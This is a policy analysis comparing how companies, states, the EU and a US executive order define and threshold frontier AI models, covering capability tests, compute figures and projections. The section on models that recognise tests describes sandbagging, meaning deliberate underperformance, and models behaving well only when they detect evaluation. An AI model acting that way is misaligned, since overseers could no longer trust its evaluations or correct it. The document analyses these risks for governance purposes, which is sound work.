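| Framework | Which models enter | Thresholds | What crossing one triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Models with strong general benchmark scores | High and critical risk in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Safeguards and senior review before release |
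| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The company's most powerful models | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Tighter security for the weights, and a safety case before release |
| Meta, 2025 | The company's most advanced models | High and critical risk in cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons | High: no release until the risk falls. Critical: development stops |
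| OpenAI, 2025 | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | High and Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All public models and some internal ones | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI, one for automated research | Planned safeguards, described in Risk Reports, with outside review of some reports |

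### Which abilities count as dangerous

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks an ability only if its possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or irreversible. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualify. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological skills, self-replication and several others as research categories that do not yet meet the criteria. The company handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them.

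A test-based rule can reasonably require that a harm be measurable, but then a danger nobody can test for has no threshold, however serious it is. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it covers a large model without anyone having to specify what might go wrong.

OpenAI classes a model as High, the lower of its two levels, if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could open new routes. In biology, a High model meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

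Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. The same model might cross this threshold at an AI company that uses it to help train its successors, but not at a travel agency.

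The threshold for automated research is the most exact and the hardest to test. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain together, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). No test of a single model can measure this speedup, so the company has to track its own research over time and judge how much of any change AI caused.

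### Biological weapons, from test to safeguard

Anthropic's first weapons threshold covers known chemical and biological agents. A model reaches it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Testers cannot have volunteers build a weapon, so they measure smaller steps. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only ordinary internet resources, and the other also used the model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans on the steps a real attempt would need. According to the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, the internet group averaged 25% and the group with the model averaged 63%.

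That result left the question open, because the groups were small and a good written plan falls far short of a working weapon. Anthropic activated stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out, as it had for its earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold.

Those protections, which the company calls ASL-3, are now the minimum it promises for any model at this threshold. They include security controls against theft of the weights and software filters that watch for dangerous conversations. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its policy changes, in which an entry from October 2024 describes how it planned to layer the defences:

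- Vetted users, such as safety testers, can get adjusted safeguards, while everyone else gets the standard ones.
- One filter reads each question, and another rescores the answer as the model writes it, so that it can stop a dangerous reply partway through.
- A small, cheap model scans conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- When someone finds a way round the filters, staff retrain them on the new trick.

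Filters also need testing. Anthropic aimed to find ways round its own filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated attack system, compared it with the reward schemes it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and met the goal in October, ahead of a January deadline. Anthropic judged its own success, although it had set out the method of comparison in advance.

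The size of any uplift depends on what the comparison group already has. If the internet group in the 2025 trial had been able to use an equally good chatbot from another company, both groups would presumably have scored about 63%, and the measured uplift would have been close to zero even though the model was just as dangerous. Comparing a model with whatever tools exist today therefore has the same weakness as a relative definition, because a dangerous model no longer qualifies once others are as good.

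OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so later releases don't raise the baseline. Anthropic's second weapons threshold, which covers new agents, gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Meta's critical level is more vulnerable to later releases because it applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under a strict reading, no model would meet that description if two companies released equally dangerous ones.

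For models at the second threshold, Anthropic promises less protection than it thinks necessary. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than those of Covid-19. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such models have security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, a level meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.

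### Responses that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic simply committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy separated what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the latter by itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

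Some promises in the new policy depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. The policy makes no fixed promise to delay in the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are careless.

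OpenAI has a similar escape clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both frameworks set fixed thresholds, but a company's response when a model crosses one can depend on what other companies do.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a British AI governance research centre, concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. It does not settle whether the change will do net good, since that depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. A conditional promise is more believable than an absolute one that competition would lead the company to break, but it gives regulators and customers less to hold the company to.

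Companies have still acted on these frameworks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development at that level, because the model could do harm from inside the company. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety measures could keep up. Since April, Anthropic's policy has expressly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if no threshold requires it.

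### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

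The order defines "frontier" by one dangerous skill, hacking, whereas the Bletchley Declaration compares models with the most advanced ones. The order does not mention training compute or require a model to be general-purpose. A program that only found flaws in software could qualify. A leading chatbot or a model that could design a pathogen would not qualify if it were poor at hacking.

A company cannot work out for itself whether the order covers its model, as it could with a compute threshold. The order's voluntary framework lets it ask the government while the model is still in development. If the answer is yes, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government would choose those partners together.

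The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools. These include covered frontier models where appropriate. The designation therefore identifies models that are both a risk and a tool defenders would want early, because the same skill at finding software flaws that concerns the NSA is useful for defense.

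Joining is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence. The order sets no penalty for a company that releases a covered model without telling anyone.

### The unpublished framework

Officials met the deadline. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Open-source developers had mostly not had that chance, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which also describes a coalition of left and right calling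 for the framework to be published.

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on September 1. The government reached an agreement with the group that month but then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On October 30 it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to provide, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The text was still secret in early November.

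The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for information classified to protect national security, which is hard to reconcile with the August reports that the framework was unclassified.

Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently already treating at least one model as covered. The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. The system therefore involves much more than testing, since companies are also showing officials whom they sell to and officials are clearing names.

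Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them. He also describes the framework as covering models whose code is not public, which would exclude open-weight models. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The records support Allen's claim about customers but do not show that officials have blocked a release. The order gives officials no power to block one, though a company that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse them. Allen points out that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology.

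### Testing comes late

Capability tests measure danger directly, or nearly so. The distilled model in the discussion of New York's law falls far below the compute threshold in the state laws, but a weapons test would identify it if it had kept the knowledge of the larger model it was trained from. A very large model with no dangerous skills would pass the same test and face no further requirements. The definition does not become outdated as training methods improve, and a model still meets it after a stronger one appears.

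A definition based on test results depends on someone running the tests. A company that doesn't test its model for weapons skills won't find any, so a law that covered only models with dangerous results would reward developers for not testing. A model must also exist before anyone can test it, and by then thieves could already have copied its weights. Heim and Koessler's proposal addresses both problems by using compute to decide who must test and the results to decide what safeguards follow. Developers can also test a model partway through training. The order's provision for models under development allows something similar, but only if the company asks.

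Test results also depend on how thoroughly testers try to draw out a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The number of attempts can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model breaks into a test computer on 10% of its attempts, it is far below a 50% threshold when given one attempt. Given seven, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%, which is above the threshold.

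This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success. Recognising success is easy in hacking, because the break-in either works or fails. In biology an attacker might have to make and test each design, so extra attempts help less. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate in its own tests was low.

Tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, so developers usually add a safety margin to get a warning before the model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold margin for growth between tests. The company later conceded that one set of its tests had not been designed to show whether this margin held, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions.

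### Models that recognise a test

A model might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it is still learning to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that its assessment may underestimate models' hidden capabilities and how often models are aware of being tested.

A model that can tell it is being tested is a bigger problem for the sabotage threshold than for the weapons and hacking thresholds. If testers want to know whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, a model that recognises the test can simply behave well. To mislead a test of whether it can design a virus, the model would have to hide what it knows. Testers can make that harder by training the model on the task itself and rewarding high scores, though a sufficiently capable model might resist even this.

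Companies can also treat a model as over the threshold because they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. This is a sensible response to weak tests, but it makes the threshold less exact than it looks, because a model can be placed over it without being shown to have the ability.

A definition based on tested capability also gets harder to apply consistently. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule this out confidently and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which is close to what crossing the threshold would have required.

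### Who draws the line

Anthropic changed its weapons and research thresholds between April and July 2026. The April threshold for new weapons applied to a model that could significantly help a group, such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. The July version covers less severe damage but requires the model to give more help, enough to replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the threat better.

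The research threshold became harder to cross. In April, progress had to be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help. By July, it also had to be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company had seen without that help, over at least three generations of models. Crossing the threshold can require the company to submit its Risk Report to outside reviewers, so the change postpones that requirement.

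A company that can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it has a conflict of interest, even if every change is an improvement. Under the April version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, though the board and an independent trust also see it. The companies can fairly reply that nobody could have written good thresholds in 2023 for abilities that no model then had. Anthropic publishes each version with a log of the changes, so outsiders can compare the April and July wording.

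The NSA has no product to sell, and it knows more about real cyberattacks than most AI developers. It also has a good reason to classify the benchmark, because developers could train models on published questions and attackers could learn which skills worry the government most. That justifies classifying the questions and perhaps the passing score, but it is a much weaker reason to classify a seven-page document that sets out how companies take part.

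Without that document, outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies the line equally to companies it favours and companies it is in dispute with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on the basis of "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same standard suits a process that judges AI models. The government could partly meet it, without revealing any test questions, by publishing the framework and the number of models it has designated.

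## How coverage grows and who can change the line

California, New York and Illinois all use a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The number of models above it rises every year even if the laws don't change, because developers keep starting larger training runs and a model that has crossed the threshold stays above it.

The number of models above an older, lower line has already grown this way. According to Epoch AI, developers trained only two models with more than 10^23 operations in 2020, but released more than 40 in 2023. By May 2025 there were at least 324. The European Commission now treats 10^23, which would have identified only the two largest models in 2020, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

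### What Epoch AI has counted

Epoch AI's list of the largest models, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 at or above 10^25 operations. Only two have estimates above 10^26. The first was Grok 3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. The other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but the plausible range starts at 5 × 10^25, so it may not have crossed the line.

The total of 33 is approximate. Epoch AI labels nine of the entries high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative, and it lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot rule out. If a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were wrong by a factor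 of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

Those 33 models came from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The number of models above a fixed line therefore grows much faster than the number of companies. The growth in models matters more in the EU, where the duty to evaluate and reduce risk applies to each model, than in California, where a large developer writes one safety framework for all its frontier models.

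### The projection to 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects how many "notable" models will pass such thresholds. A model is notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, expensive, widely used or historically important.

The method starts with the largest training run of each future year, which depends on how much a developer spends on chips, how much computing a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. Using figures within Epoch AI's ranges, a $10 billion cluster of Nvidia H100 chips at $36,000 each, including servers and networking, would give:

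- Chips: $10 billion ÷ $36,000 ≈ 280,000
- Speed at 40% utilisation: 280,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.12 × 10^20 operations a second
- Total over 100 days: 1.12 × 10^20 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 9.7 × 10^26 operations

In the median scenario, each year spending triples, chips give about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, and runs get a little longer. Together these changes make the largest run grow about 4.6-fold a year.

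Epoch AI then projects the compute of the other models by assuming roughly the pattern seen from 2010 to 2024, when a few models each year used nearly as much compute as the largest and many used far less. It draws the expected number of models from that distribution and counts how many exceed a given threshold. The three scenarios differ in spending, the number of models, and how many of them stay close to the largest.

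| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | Total above 10^26 by 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 80 | 528 |

Thirteen Epoch AI staff made their own forecasts to check two of the inputs, and the method did fairly well when applied to past data over five years. An early version of the median scenario put $300 billion into the largest cluster in 2030. Epoch AI cut this to $200 billion because training all the projected models would have needed too much electricity. The shape of the distribution is a weaker point, since using an unusual past year instead of the average can change the counts by up to a factor of two.

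Regulators would probably face more models than these. Epoch AI counts each base model once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built by training V3 further, are one entry. A law that requires a new report for each substantially modified version could treat them as two. The count also includes only notable models, which leaves out a larger share of the total as a threshold falls further behind the leading models. Of the 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, fewer than half counted as notable.

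The forecast is hard to check. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, barely more than Grok 3. If the record had grown 4.6 times a year, it would have increased about elevenfold between February 2025 and September 2026, to roughly 5 × 10^27. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than the median scenario assumed, or companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to notice them. Epoch AI had already observed that leading developers were releasing fewer training details. Outsiders therefore cannot say whether the number of models above 10^26 is closer to the 10 or the 30 projected for the start of 2027.

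### Why one kind of line fills up

As a simplified example, suppose developers release 40 models every 18 months, about how long the largest training run takes to grow tenfold in the median scenario. In each batch, 4 models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, 8 use between a hundredth and a tenth, 12 use between a thousandth and a hundredth, and the other 16 use less.

| Batch | Largest run | New models above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 | Models above a tenth of the largest run |
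|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10^27 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 10^28 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Third | 10^29 | 24 | 40 | 4 |

The number of models released in each batch never rises in this example, yet the fixed line covers ten times as many models after three years. Part of the increase comes from adding each batch to the last. The rest comes from the line's position in the distribution moving lower, so that it covers only the leading models at first and later the mid-range ones too. Epoch AI expects 10^26, the compute of a leading model in 2025, to be that of an average model in 2030.

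A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run rises with each new record, and older models eventually fall below it. The number of models it covers depends on how many developers keep up with the leader. In Epoch AI's scenarios, between 3 and 56 new models a year would meet the threshold by 2030, so the number will stay steady only if competition at the top remains limited.

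Raising a fixed line once would limit coverage only temporarily. Epoch AI projects more than 100 models above 10^27 FLOP by 2030, so raising the line from 10^26 to 10^27 would exclude only about half of the models it would otherwise cover.

Drawing the relative line requires knowing the size of the largest training run. If that run is Grok 4's, a tenth of it is 5 × 10^25 operations. That is half California's threshold, so the relative line would currently cover more models than the fixed one. If a company has trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations without disclosing it, the line is at 5 × 10^26, and Grok 3 is below it. The Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month rule avoids this problem by comparing the test scores of models already in wide use. The European Commission is better placed than most to find the largest run, because developers must send it a compute estimate for any model they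 expect to pass 10^25 operations.

### California's yearly review

Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the statutory definition of a covered developer would have lasted until January 1, 2027. After that, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation and reviewed the definition annually. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the new definition might use a model's abilities or a developer's finances instead of compute alone.

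The Attorney General could use this power to include only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the office found that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, might pose a substantial catastrophic risk, it had to promptly send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. Legislators removed both the power and the duty to send such proposals in September 2025.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* replaced them. By January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, the state's Department of Technology must report on whether and how to update three definitions. The department should aim for "frontier model" to cover foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", "frontier developer" to cover companies at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to cover well-resourced ones.

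The statute has a fixed definition and a review with a relative aim. As more ordinary models pass 10^26, that aim supports raising the threshold. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave more efficient training as a reason for flexibility, which supports lowering it. The section does not specify which should prevail. The department has to consider developments "relevant to the purposes" of the law, and since those purposes concern catastrophic risk, it could justify recommending a higher threshold, a lower one or a different measure.

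The department must also consider whether developers can know their status before they begin training or deployment, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether people other than the developer can verify the result. The July version required the same of the Attorney General. The table applies these three criteria to the main kinds of definition.

| Definition | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
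|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | Yes | Mostly, except for models built on other models | Partly, from chip and cloud records |
| A tenth of the largest run | Only if the state announces the number in advance | Yes, once announced | Not if the largest run is secret |
| Rank on benchmarks | No | No, it needs a choice of tests | Yes, for released models |
| Tested dangerous ability | No | No | Only with deep access to the model |
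| Company spending on AI | Yes | Fairly | Partly, from audited accounts |

These tests favour compute and money, the two measures California already uses, and none of them measures whether a definition covers the models that could do the most harm. A definition could do well on all three and still exclude a dangerous distilled model. But the department does not have to treat the tests as decisive, and the committee expected that it might recommend criteria based on capabilities.

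The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state's act, and this instruction could limit the review more. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California's reviewers would have to give weight to a federal threshold that came from their own state. If California changed its threshold alone, New York and Illinois would still have the old one, and the same model could count as a frontier model in those states but not in California. The Center for Data Innovation expects such definitions to diverge and wants Congress to prevent it.

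The California Department of Technology took comments through an online form until June 1, 2026, with separate questions on each of the three definitions, and told contributors that it might publish their responses under their names. It had posted no draft by May. In August the state's register of agency reports still listed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, describes the choice of which companies the law should cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

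Even if legislators turned a recommendation from a January 2027 report into a bill that year, the change would normally not take effect until January 2028. By then, in Epoch AI's median scenario, about 80 notable models would be above 10^26.

### The Commission's power to amend

In the EU, the European Commission supervises developers and can also change the thresholds. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law without the full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

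The article lets the Commission change the number and add benchmarks and indicators, so it could move away from compute without new legislation. The article gives two examples of developments that might justify a change, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. As in California, these can support opposite changes to the number. The article's reference to the state of the art suggests that the threshold is meant to be relative to the most advanced models, which favours raising the number.

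The Commission has not used the power. In April 2026 Bertuzzi described the pressure to update the threshold as an early test of whether the Act can adapt while remaining predictable.

### A new definition that needs Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025, covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it is general-purpose. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition by rule, but it takes effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution approving it and the resolution becomes law.

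A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Approval is therefore about as hard as passing a new statute. The Secretary's proposal would put a text before Congress, but Congress would not have to vote on it.

The bill's duties make this caution understandable. Developers of covered systems would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered system, including an open-weight one, without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. An agency that could lower the line by itself could impose all of this on hundreds of companies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests that the senators allowed for a new definition because more efficient training could leave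 high-risk systems below the line.

The bill makes it equally hard to raise the threshold. Unless Congress changed it, the Department of Energy would have to test every model that passed 10^26 operations, perhaps 235 notable ones by 2030, until the programme expired seven years after enactment. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would include ways to account for more efficient training, which resembles the advisory role of California's Department of Technology. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) recorded no action on the bill by June 2026 beyond its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

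### Flexibility and legal certainty

The three procedures differ most in what happens when legislators do nothing. In Europe, the Commission's proposed change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California and under the Senate bill, a proposed change fails unless a majority approves it. If the Commission proposes nothing, Europe's existing threshold also stays in place, and the category keeps growing.

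Developers have good reason to want a stable threshold. Epoch AI assumes that a leading training run lasts about 100 days, and a company has to buy or rent the chips long before the run starts. If an agency lowered the threshold halfway through a run, a developer that had planned to stay below it could face duties it had not budgeted for, such as protecting the weights from the first day of training. Applying a new threshold only to runs that begin after a notice period would remove most of this problem.

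Raising the line disrupts plans much less than lowering it, since it only releases developers from duties. This is a reason to let an agency raise the number quickly but leave lowering it to the legislature, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act did. The arrangement works well if the law is meant to follow a small leading group, but poorly if the law is about danger. If someone showed that a model trained with 10^25 operations could help make a weapon, the urgent change would be to lower the line. Europe has some protection against this problem because the Commission can designate one dangerous model without lowering the line for everyone else.

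A legislature could also write future increases into the law, so developers would know the threshold years in advance. But it would have to guess the rate of growth. Suppose California had set the threshold at 10^26 in February 2025 and made it grow 4.6-fold each year, to match Epoch AI's median scenario. By September 2026 it would have been about 1.1 × 10^27, more than twice the largest known training run, so the law would have covered no publicly known model.

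A yearly adjustment based on real figures would avoid that mistake. A regulator could collect compute totals in confidence, find the largest run, and announce each autumn the threshold for training begun the next year. The notifications the Commission already receives would supply most of the data. California would first need a new reporting duty, because the transparency reports required by SB 53 do not have to include how much compute went into a model.

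## The same models under each definition

The six main definitions classify the same models differently, and they differ most on open-weight models from China. Some of the models are older than the rules, so the fairest comparison is to apply each definition as if it had been in force when the model came out. GPT-4 appears twice, as of March 2023 and December 2026.

### How much compute each model took

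Most of the figures are estimates. Epoch AI calculated the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 3 from the hardware and length of each training run. It had better information about Grok 3, including statements from xAI and Elon Musk.

DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3, the model it trained further to make R1. R1 would have reached the European threshold only if that further training had used about twice as many operations as V3 did.

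Two Chinese open-weight models from 2026 need a calculation. Both use only some of their parameters for each token. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens. The other is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The newsletter genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, gives the number in use for each token as 104.2 billion. The amount of training data is the uncertain part, but the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the previous model, which is a useful lower guess. The usual formula then gives:

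- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24
- Kimi K3 with K2's data: 6 × 1.042 × 10^11 × 1.55 × 10^13 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24
- Kimi K3 with as much data as V4 Pro: 6 × 1.042 × 10^11 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, roughly five times as many as V4 Pro. None of these totals includes reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
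|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24, plus further training | Developer's figure for V3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 9.7 × 10^24, plus reinforcement learning | Formula, from reported size and data |
| Kimi K3 | No confirmed figure, probably 10^25 to 10^26 | Formula, with the data guessed |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (protein model) | 6 × 10^23 | Formula, from reported size and data |
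| Veo 3 (Google's video generator) | Undisclosed, probably above 10^25 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| o4-mini (small OpenAI model) | Undisclosed, probably below 10^25 | Epoch AI, from its small size |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed | No estimate |

Epoch AI includes Veo 3 based on a comparison with Meta's video model, Movie Gen. Meta reported slightly under 10^25 operations for Movie Gen, and Google's models produced better results with far more hardware available.

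### Whether any model had passed 10^26 by 2025

Published accounts conflict on whether any existing model met the threshold in California's law when Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says no current foundation model did, and describes the threshold as "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released seven months before the signing, was trained with 4.6 times the threshold amount of compute.

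Epoch AI is right that Grok 3 exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its estimate for the model is one of those it trusts most, and would have to be almost five times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold. Developers' own figures also rule out a gap of several orders of magnitude, since Meta reported in 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, more than a third of the threshold.

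Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. It puts the training cost at about $490 million, based on rental prices of roughly $2 an hour for an H100 chip. That would pay for about 245 million chip-hours. At 10^15 operations a second, the chips could have performed 8.8 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the run would have stayed below 10^26 only if they had averaged less than about 11% of their top speed.

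Brookings's claim that no model met the threshold would have been correct in October 2023, when the Biden administration chose the number, though GPT-4 was already at about a fifth of it. If no model had passed the threshold by September 2025, SB 53 would have applied only to developers that intended to train a frontier model.

It is less clear how many models had passed the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote that only a few had, from companies including OpenAI and xAI. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, counted three, and their chart, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows GPT-4.5 near the top alongside Grok 3 and Grok 4. The two xAI models were above the threshold, but Epoch AI's own list of large models puts GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10^25. That estimate is low-precision, and GPT-4.5 would be above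 the threshold if the true figure were 1.6 times higher, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI had passed.

### Nine models and six definitions

| Model | UK and Bletchley wording | Forum's twelve-month rule | EU presumption | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | 2026 order, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | In | In | In | Out | Out | Probably out |
| GPT-4, December 2026 | Out | Out | In | Out | Out | Out |
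| Grok 3, 2025 | In | In | In | In | In | Probably out |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Arguable | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Probably out | Probably in | Too close to call | Out | Out | Out |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Arguable | In | Probably in | Probably out | Probably out | Out |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, 2023 | UK out, Bletchley only if "relevant" | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Veo 3, 2025 | UK out, Bletchley only if "relevant" | Out | Probably in | Probably out | Probably out | Out |
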